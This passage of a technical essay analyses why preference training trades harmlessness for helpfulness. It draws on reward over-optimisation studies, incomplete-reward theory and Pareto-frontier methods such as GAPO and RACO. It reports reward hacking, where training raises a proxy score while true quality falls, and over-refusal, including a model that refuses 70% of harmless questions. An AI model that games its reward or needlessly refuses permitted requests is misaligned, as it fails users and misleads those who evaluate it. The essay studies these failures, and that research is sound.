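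The pattern depends on the weights. With $x + 2y$, the run passes through (4, 6) and ends at (0, 10), so helpfulness is the score that falls. With $x$ alone, it goes to (8, 2) and then (10, 0), so harmlessness stays level before it falls. Anthropic's helpful-only run may have followed this course.

Harmlessness falls unusually far here because the limit is straight. If the limit is instead the curve $x^2 + y^2 = 100$, training on $2x + y$ reaches it at about (8.5, 5.3), moves along it to (8.9, 4.5) and stops. Harmlessness then falls by only 0.8 points, because each further gain in helpfulness lowers harmlessness by more than the last.

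Karwowski and colleagues also show that the reward gained per unit of distance shrinks as steepest ascent meets new faces. In the first example, it drops from 2.24 to 0.71 at the limit. From this they derive a stopping rule, which requires an upper bound on the angle between the reward and the objective that people care about. Here the angle between the reward $2x + y$ and harmlessness is about 63 degrees, so the rule would stop the run when the gain drops below 2.0. This happens at (6, 4), where harmlessness peaks. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

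### A turn with slack left over

In the two-score example, the limit on training is also the frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the full polytope, these can be different. Suppose that a model has one prompt to answer and four possible replies, and that its reward is the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |
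| Curt refusal | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal with safe advice | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Full answer | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Here the polytope contains every way of dividing probability among the replies, and the run hits a face when the probability of some reply reaches zero. If the model starts with equal probabilities and follows steepest ascent, it goes through these stages:

| Stage | Nonsense | Curt refusal | Safe advice | Full answer | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
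|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| No nonsense left | 0% | 25% | 33% | 42% | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| No curt refusals left | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Harmlessness rises as the model stops producing nonsense, then falls as full answers replace refusals. But when it starts to fall, a quarter of the replies are still curt refusals. By replacing these with safe advice, the model could still raise average helpfulness from 2.58 to 2.83 without reducing harmlessness. The reward contains no errors, and the total rises throughout.

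Training a real language model is messier than this example, because the model gives every reply at least a tiny probability and each update affects its answers to many prompts at once. But the example shows that a model can start trading harmlessness for helpfulness before it has made all the available joint gains.

### When a higher reward no longer means better replies

Errors in the reward can also cause gains to reverse. The classic measurements are from OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human judgements, the researchers replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against those.

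The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. That is about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain would have disappeared.

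Larger reward models and more preference data raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. Larger language models reached their peak true score at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't raise the true score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the reward aren't enough to explain the fall. If the reward equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for reward selects partly for quality and partly for noise. The share of the gain that is real is

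$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of any gain in reward is real, so quality still improves as the reward rises. A constant error matters even less because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding the same number to every score doesn't change which reply is best.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout those data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Anthropic's over-trained models may have done something similar with advice to see a therapist, which is good advice in some conversations but not most.

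*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a simple example with three replies. The model writes two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. To see how quality changes, suppose that the spurious score is 1 for the rare reply and 0 for the others. The rare reply then has the highest reward, at 0.64, against 0.54 and 0.36. The best model under each KL penalty behaves as follows:

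| KL penalty | Share of rare replies | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.025 | 69% | 0.55 |

With a moderate penalty, the model mostly shifts from the 0.6 reply to the 0.9 reply, but with a weak penalty it shifts to the bad reply whose reward is too high. Only one quality is involved here, so its rise and fall can't reflect a trade-off between two qualities.

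### What newer work adds

Later research makes the rise and fall look less inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, as optimisation gets stronger, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these occurs depends on how the errors relate to the replies that optimisation favours.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning training run in which accuracy began to fall very early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. A sample of 84 is small, but the finished model also did much worse on a test of 320 examples, where 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that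 a reward is still reliable.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also supports the idea that unfamiliar replies cause the fall. It generated many answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and picked the one with the highest reward for each problem. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. When the method subtracted an estimate of the reward's uncertainty from each score, accuracy kept improving.

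Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far preference data can take a model. In their theory, the average gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence raises the limit until $K$ reaches $\log(1 + 2pM)$. Beyond that point, only more data can raise the limit, and further divergence risks over-optimisation.

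They tested the effect of data by varying $M$ from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. The best gain they could reach grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. But they only selected among replies from an existing model or reweighted them, so it's uncertain how well this result applies to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than selection does, so $\log(1 + 2pM)$ isn't a usable stopping point for runs like Anthropic's.

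Still, the formula suggests that dataset size poorly explains why harmlessness would suffer first. Anthropic's April datasets had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. If we treat each quality separately and set $p$ to 1, the larger dataset raises the limit by only about 4%.

The kind of data may matter more. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends mainly on how accurately a reward ranks the best replies. Anthropic's harmlessness data contained few good refusals, so the preference model could have been particularly unreliable when scoring the most harmless replies.

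### Two scores can peak at different times

Over-optimisation can make helpfulness and harmlessness diverge even if there is no limit on how far both can improve. Suppose each true score follows Gao and colleagues' formula with $\alpha = 1$, but the reward is less robust for harmlessness, so $\beta$ is 0.4 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness. These values are invented, and Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to one overall score, not two separate ones.

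| KL divergence | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness scores both rise until the divergence reaches about 20. Harmlessness then falls while helpfulness keeps rising until about 106. A run that ended at a divergence of 100 would look just like one that had reached a frontier and started to trade harmlessness for helpfulness.

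The sum is what distinguishes them in this example. When a model slides along a real frontier under an accurate reward, it accepts a loss on one score only if the gain on the other is worth more under the reward's weights. The true weighted total therefore keeps rising, as it did from 16 to 20 in the run from (6, 4) to (10, 0). **Over-optimisation can make the true weighted total fall.**

Errors in the reward don't always lower the true total. If the reward in the table counted helpfulness double, the true weighted total would rise from 6.7 to 7.0 between the last two rows, even though those errors caused the loss of harmlessness. A falling total is evidence that training hasn't been increasing an accurate reward, but a rising total is possible with either an accurate reward or a flawed one. We would also need to calculate the total with the weights used in the run, because different weights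 could make a sensible trade-off look like a loss.

Collecting new feedback during training can delay the trade-off. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into $k$ equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true score. In the example, using three stages would raise harmlessness at a divergence of 100 from 0.8 to 5.2. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

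Dai and colleagues collected new labels in each of their three rounds of training, which may be one reason the training produced such large gains on both scores.

Over-optimisation also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. So a developer who drops the separate preference model can still train past the point where replies stop improving.

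### Paying for one quality with the other

Even an accurate reward can favour lopsided replies if it adds the two scores. Wang and colleagues compare two replies by their chances of beating a reference reply. The first has a 90% chance on each quality, while the second has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other.

Preference-model scores are on a log-odds scale, on which a probability $p$ becomes $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, the two replies earn the same total:

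$$2.20 + 2.20 \approx -0.20 + 4.60 \approx 4.39$$

Training on the raw sum therefore gives the model no reason to prefer the balanced reply.

Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transformation instead adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The product is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the balanced reply and $0.45 \times 0.99 \approx 0.45$ for the other. With a KL penalty of 1, training would raise the odds of the balanced reply over the other by a factor of about 1.8. Each product is the probability that a reply is good on both counts, if people's judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given prompt and reply.

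Summing the raw rewards could cause the trade-off late in training because the reward for a quality keeps rising even when that quality is already good. Suppose a model's replies have a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness. A change that raises the helpfulness figure to 99% and cuts the harmlessness figure to 60% increases the sum from 4.39 to 5.00, but the chance that a reply beats the reference on both falls from 81% to 59%.

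An Elo plot could make this exchange look like a net gain. Elo scores also use a log-odds scale, so helpfulness would gain about 417 points and harmlessness would lose about 311. Like the weights in the (2, 2) example, summing raw scores changes which outcome training aims for without reducing what the model could achieve.

Anthropic's HH run used one preference model to score every conversation, so it didn't add two scores for each reply. But it averaged rewards across prompts, so gains on ordinary requests can similarly offset losses on red-teaming prompts, and vice versa.

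The spread of the scores also matters. If helpfulness scores vary four times as much as harmlessness scores among a model's replies, helpfulness largely determines which replies have the highest sum, even if the two scores are weighted equally. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared two ways of combining a pair of rewards while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the training added the raw rewards and then rescaled the sum, the reward with the larger variance dominated, and accuracy peaked early and drifted down. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the training rescaled each reward before adding them.

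*GDPO* (2026) identifies a related problem in GRPO, a popular training method that generates a group of replies to each prompt and scores each reply relative to the group. In a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1 after rescaling, and so do total rewards of 0 and 2. A reply that scores higher than the other on both qualities may get no more credit than one that scores higher on only one. Rescaling each reward separately preserves more of the difference.

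The same problem could plausibly grow during an HH run, although neither result concerns helpfulness and harmlessness. Once a model refuses nearly every dangerous request, its harmlessness scores may hardly vary, so they would have little influence on the next update. Helpfulness scores could then push the model towards compliance until harmful replies became common enough for harmlessness scores to influence updates again.

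### When the reward leaves a quality out

The helpful-only run gave harmlessness little or no weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises some of the things people care about and ignores the rest. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people prefer more of each. Raising any attribute uses up a fixed, shared resource, which limits the possible combinations. A machine optimises a reward that depends on only some of the attributes.

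They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise one that the reward includes. That would increase the reward, so the state wouldn't be final.

This happened when we trained on $x$ alone in the (2, 2) example. The run went to (8, 2), then lost its remaining harmlessness as it moved to (10, 0). If people value the outcome at $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so that each extra point of a quality matters less than the last, the value rises from 2.8 to 4.2 and then falls to 3.2. People still end up better off than at the start.

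Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further assumptions to show that people lose without limit. At least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Pushing the world too far in any direction must also be either impossible or undesirable. More precisely, for every level of value $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ must form a compact set, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while the value stays at least $u$. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete reward for long enough eventually makes people worse off than they were at the start.

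They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the last two start out high. Optimising a reward that includes any two of these attributes eventually leaves people worse off. When the reward covers revenue and engagement, the overall value rises at first and then falls.

The helpful-only run only roughly matches the theorem's setup. Its helpfulness labels already favoured some polite refusals, and training stopped while the model could still improve. The theorem also assumes that the missing attributes compete with the included ones for a fixed resource, so it can't be used to show whether helpfulness and harmlessness compete. A language model that gets better at recognising dangerous requests can improve on both, which is like raising the limit of 10 that the theorem keeps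 fixed in the example.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people change the reward while the machine works. If the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough, people can keep gaining by updating the reward to cover whichever attributes currently matter most to them at the margin. In preference training, this might mean giving harmlessness more weight once it starts to fall, much as Dai and colleagues' adjustable penalty does.

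## How can a binding frontier be told from a run that stopped short of it?

A binding frontier, an error in the reward and an unbalanced sum of rewards can all bend a run's path in the same way. To find out whether the run could still have improved on both scores, we need to compare it with something else, such as another method applied to the same model. We can look for a model that does better on both scores, check whether each loss on one score came with a gain on the other, vary the reward weights, or see whether the limit moves when something else changes.

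The answer also depends on which frontier we mean:

- The frontier of a method is the best that one training recipe can do with a given starting model and data, for example by training for longer or changing the weights.
- The frontier of a model is the best that any training could get out of that starting model.
- The frontier of a task is the best that any model could do with the information in the conversation.

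A method's frontier can't lie beyond the model's, and the model's can't lie beyond the task's. A run may therefore have reached its method's frontier while a different method could still improve both scores.

### Did another method do better on both scores?

One model dominates another if it is better on helpfulness or harmlessness and no worse on the other. A single dominating model is enough to show that a run stopped short of its model's frontier. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the run reached the frontier, because nobody can try every method.

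The obvious candidate to dominate the HH run comes from the same paper. Bai and colleagues designed constitutional AI to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, using 16 written principles instead. The first stage produces SL-CAI:

1. The helpful-only model answers a red-teaming prompt, often harmfully. In one example, someone wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
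2. The researchers instruct the model to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle. It points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, and now advises against hacking.
4. The criticism and rewriting are repeated, for four rounds per prompt across 182,831 prompts.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, along with the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests.

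In the second stage, SL-CAI generates two replies to each harmful prompt, and another language model compares them using one of the principles. One principle favours the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Each comparison is labelled with probabilities, so the preference model can learn that some choices are closer than others. The preference model trains on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then starts from SL-CAI and produces RL-CAI.

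Bai and colleagues also had the judging model write out its reasoning before choosing. This made its labels overconfident, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The resulting model seemed slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful than the other RL-CAI model.

Graders judged the RL-CAI models less harmful than the human-feedback (HH) models at a given level of helpfulness, so on those scores an RL-CAI snapshot dominates any equally helpful HH snapshot.

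However, the RL-CAI runs started from SL-CAI, which already had better scores on both measures than the HH run's starting model. This hardly matters for the frontier of the model, because SL-CAI was made from a pre-trained model and its supervised stage is just part of a different method. But it matters a lot for the frontier of the method, because the HH reward might have produced an equally good model if that run had also started from SL-CAI.

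A bigger problem is that graders preferred the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which favored RL-CAI. Bai and colleagues found that RL-CAI was virtually never evasive, and they had worded some of its principles to discourage overreaction. RL-CAI could therefore have gained Elo points over the HH model without being any less harmful.

The predicted harmfulness score, which doesn't penalise evasiveness, also fell during the RL-CAI runs. This suggests that training made the models less harmful and also improved how they refuse. But the HH model improved on this score too, and the score doesn't measure helpfulness, so it can't establish dominance.

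If harmlessness includes explaining a refusal, the HH run probably stopped short of what its model could do. The comparison doesn't show whether the run stopped short if harmlessness only means avoiding harm.

### When a dominating model is worse

Dominance is also only as convincing as the two scores. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained four models from the same starting point. One learned to be more helpful and another, from the same data with the labels swapped, to be less helpful. The other two learned to be more and less harmless. Subtracting the parameters of each opposing pair gives a "preference vector" $\phi$, and the researchers added both vectors to the starting model:

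$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the two $\eta$ values set the strength of each quality without any further training. Liang and colleagues compared the result with Safe RLHF and with Reward Soup, which trains one model for each goal and averages their parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

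| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21% |
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 19% |
| Preference vectors from DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% |
| Preference vectors from PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 70% |

The PPO version scores higher than all the others on helpfulness and harmlessness (the first two columns), but it refused 70% of a set of harmless factual questions, so few people would call it helpful. These scores came from preference models that were trained on a safety dataset and may be poor at detecting needless refusals of ordinary questions.

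A method's lead on both scores can also disappear under a different judge. Reward Soup beats Safe RLHF on both scores in the table, but when GPT-4o judged the models, Safe RLHF was slightly more helpful and Reward Soup slightly more harmless. A claim that one method has moved past another's frontier therefore needs more than one judge and a separate count of false refusals.

### Did each loss buy a gain?

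Along a frontier, a gain on one score comes with a loss on the other. If both scores fall between two snapshots, the earlier one is better on both, so the later one can't be on the frontier. A fall in the true weighted total is also evidence that the run was not following an accurate reward.

The late HH run passes this check on Elo scores. Its predicted harmfulness did not get worse, however, so by that measure it was still making joint gains when training ended.

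The choice of prompts can also create an apparent trade-off. Bai and colleagues scored the successive rewrites in constitutional AI with three preference models, trained on human judgements of helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with each rewrite, while the helpfulness score fell. All the prompts were red-teaming prompts, where a helpfulness score tends to reward giving dangerous help, so at least part of the fall was what the researchers wanted.

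We can measure a real cost in helpfulness only on requests that deserve an answer. Li and colleagues ran such a test on GAPO, their method for improving helpfulness and harmlessness scores together. GPT-4o judged helpfulness on 129 prompts chosen to be unlikely to invite harmful content, and harmlessness on 83 red-teaming prompts. GAPO did well on both compared with its starting model, and was competitive with models trained for one goal alone. These results make its joint gains more convincing than the reward-model scores alone would.

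Even a real exchange doesn't prove that a frontier is binding, as the example with four replies showed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give another example, with two prompts and two possible replies to each. Two goals favour opposite replies to both prompts, so they seem to be in complete conflict. At the start, the model leans towards goal 2's choice on one prompt and is undecided on the other. Training gives goal 1 a weight of 5% and goal 2 a weight of 95%. Each goal has a loss, where lower is better:

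| Point in training | Loss on goal 1 | Loss on goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| After one ordinary step on the weighted sum | 1.47 | 0.37 |
| After one step chosen to help both goals | 1.39 | 0.39 |

The ordinary step improves goal 2 but makes goal 1 worse. The other step improves both, by moving towards goal 1 on the prompt where it was doing badly and towards goal 2 on the undecided prompt. So checking whether one goal got worse as the other improved can rule out movement along a frontier, but can't confirm it.

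### Do different weights trace one curve?

If training always found the best model for a given weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness, repeating it with different weightings would give different points on the frontier. In practice, training changes the model in many small steps and can get stuck short of the frontier.

In terms of the arrows that show where each score rises fastest, a model is stuck when the two arrows point in exactly opposite directions, or when one has no length. No small change then improves both scores. Li and colleagues call such a model Pareto-stationary. Formally, there is no direction $d$ for which

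$$\nabla J_{\text{help}} \cdot d > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla J_{\text{harm}} \cdot d > 0$$

where $\nabla J$ is the arrow, or gradient, for each score. When training can change the parameters freely, every model on the frontier is Pareto-stationary. The reverse isn't true, because the definition only considers small changes.

Suppose, for example, that a model has just one parameter:

| Parameter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
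|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |

From 1, a small change in either direction helps one score and hurts the other. Going past 2 makes both worse at first, so a run that only takes small uphill steps will stay between 0 and 2 whatever weights it uses. The results would fall on a line where helpfulness and harmlessness add up to 8, but a model at 5 beats every point on that line. A tidy curve therefore shows what a method can reach, but little about what the model can do.

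A sweep of weights can also skip parts of the true frontier. If the only attainable models score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), all three are on the frontier. But maximizing a weighted sum never selects (4, 4), because one of the others always has a higher weighted total.

### What the gradient methods found

GAPO builds on an older method called MGDA, which updates a model to improve every goal at once and stops at a Pareto-stationary point. At each step, MGDA combines the two gradients in the proportions that make their weighted average shortest. If that average is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary. Otherwise, a small step along it improves both scores.

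Li and colleagues point out that MGDA improves both goals by about the same amount at each step, so a goal that is already close to its best can hold the other back. GAPO rescales the gradients first, which lets the goal with more room to improve move faster. They trained Mistral-7B with each method on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on two sets of prompts:

| Test prompts | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
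|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Anthropic's data | MGDA | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| Anthropic's data | GAPO | 12.56 | 9.82 |

GAPO did better on both scores in both tests, so MGDA had stopped short of Mistral-7B's frontier on these measures. MGDA may have converged to a poor stationary point or not yet reached one. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the gradients from only the model's last layer. A change elsewhere in the model might have improved both scores even where those gradients indicated no way to improve both.

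The reward models used in training also produced these scores, so some of GAPO's advantage could be over-optimisation. The GPT-4o tests reduce that concern for the comparison with the starting model, but a small lead over MGDA, like the one in helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, may not reflect a real advantage.

The researchers also trained a version of GAPO with four different weights on helpfulness, from 0.2 to 0.8, and compared it with ordinary training on a weighted sum of rewards. GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Neither method's curve can be the model's whole frontier, because each has points that the other improves on. Averaging the parameters of two single-goal models gave a third curve, which lay entirely inside the other two.

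Chen and colleagues reached a similar result without a reward model. Their method, RACO, calculates a DPO-style loss for each goal and starts from the weighted sum of the two gradients. It then adjusts the step to help whichever goal would gain least, and limits the adjustment so that a goal with a small weight can't dominate the step.

They trained four models with about 4 billion parameters each, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 3, using five weights from 0.2 to 0.8. RACO generally gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than either ordinary training on the weighted loss or AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. When harmlessness had a high weight, however, RACO was often slightly less harmless than the other methods and much more helpful. This is a different balance between the two goals, so it doesn't show that the other methods had stopped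 short of the frontier at those weights.

GPT-5.1 also compared the replies and was told to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival. With equal weights, it won 47% to 71%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RACO converges only to points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. Ordinary training would stop at such a point too. Both methods were therefore minimizing the same loss, with the same data and starting model, but they ended up with different trade-offs. Either they converged to different stationary points or at least one of them hadn't converged. Either way, the curve from ordinary training is poor evidence of the model's limit.

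RACO's curve may not be the limit either. Chen and colleagues say that their proof doesn't imply global Pareto optimality, and it covers exact gradients, while real training estimates them from small batches of data.

The December HH run used a single mixture of data and prompts, so we can't check whether other weights would have produced a better curve. A sweep with GAPO or RACO from the same 52-billion-parameter starting model would be a much stronger test of the frontier than training the HH model for longer.

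### Does the limit move with the size of the model?

If a curve shifts when researchers use a larger model, it was not the frontier of the task. Meta found such a shift when it trained Llama 3. It tried many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then plotted each model's violation rate (how often its replies break the safety policy) against its false refusal rate.

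The 70-billion-parameter model balanced the two rates better and needed a smaller share of safety data to reach a similar level of safety. Meta attributes this to larger models being better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, which resemble harmful requests but deserve an answer. In the threshold example, too, better discrimination improved both scores.

The smaller model's curve may still have been close to its own frontier. The plot can't show whether it was, because only the data mixture and model size vary in it. A different way of writing the training examples might have moved the curve at either size.

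### Does the limit move with the style of the refusals?

Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that changing how refusals are written can make a large difference. They split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow it. They trained the same models on different versions of the refusals while keeping the requests fixed. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and no preference training.

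Each model learned from 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results included:

| Refusals in the training data | Safe XSTest requests answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
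| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on statements and reasons refused on the grounds that the request could cause harm, while the model trained only on reasons explained how. Both refused to explain how to blow up a house. Kim and Kim think stock statements teach a model to react to superficial features of a request, such as the words "blow up", because the same statement opens the responses to many different harmful requests.

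The models trained only on reasons answered a few more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, so this isn't quite dominance, and part of the improvement could come from a more lenient threshold. But discrimination seems to have improved as well. Using the formulas from the threshold example, $d'$ rises from about 1.8 in the first row to about 2.5 in the last, whichever set of harmful requests we use. On four sets of prompts designed to get around safety training, the model trained only on reasons complied with 20% on average, compared with 21% for the one trained on statements and reasons.

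Rewriting 256 examples greatly reduced false refusals with little loss of safety, so the trade-off in the first row was mostly below the frontier of Llama-3.1-8B. The result is relevant to Anthropic's HH run, whose preference data contained few good explanations, but it doesn't show that better explanations would have had the same effect in reinforcement learning on a much larger model.

### What would remain at the limit of the task

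Good replies are stronger evidence of what a task allows than of what a particular model can learn. Plaut's training data, for instance, contained attempts that were both safe and helpful, so the task allowed them even if his smaller models couldn't learn to produce them reliably.

Some conflict would remain for any model, because people with different intentions can send identical messages. Suppose that 100 people ask the same question about a toxic chemical, and five of them want to hurt someone. A model that sees only the question has to treat all 100 in the same way, or choose between them at random:

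| Reply | Other people helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer to everyone | 95 | 5 |
| Full answer to a random 80% | 76 | 4 |
| Safety advice without production details | 80 | 1 |
| Refusal to everyone | 0 | 0 |

If a model can only answer fully or refuse, helping 76 of the 95 means also helping four of the five attackers. Safety advice helps more of the 95 and fewer attackers, so a trade-off between answering and refusing can lie well inside the frontier of the task. But no training could make the model help all 95 and none of the five unless the model learned more about who was asking.
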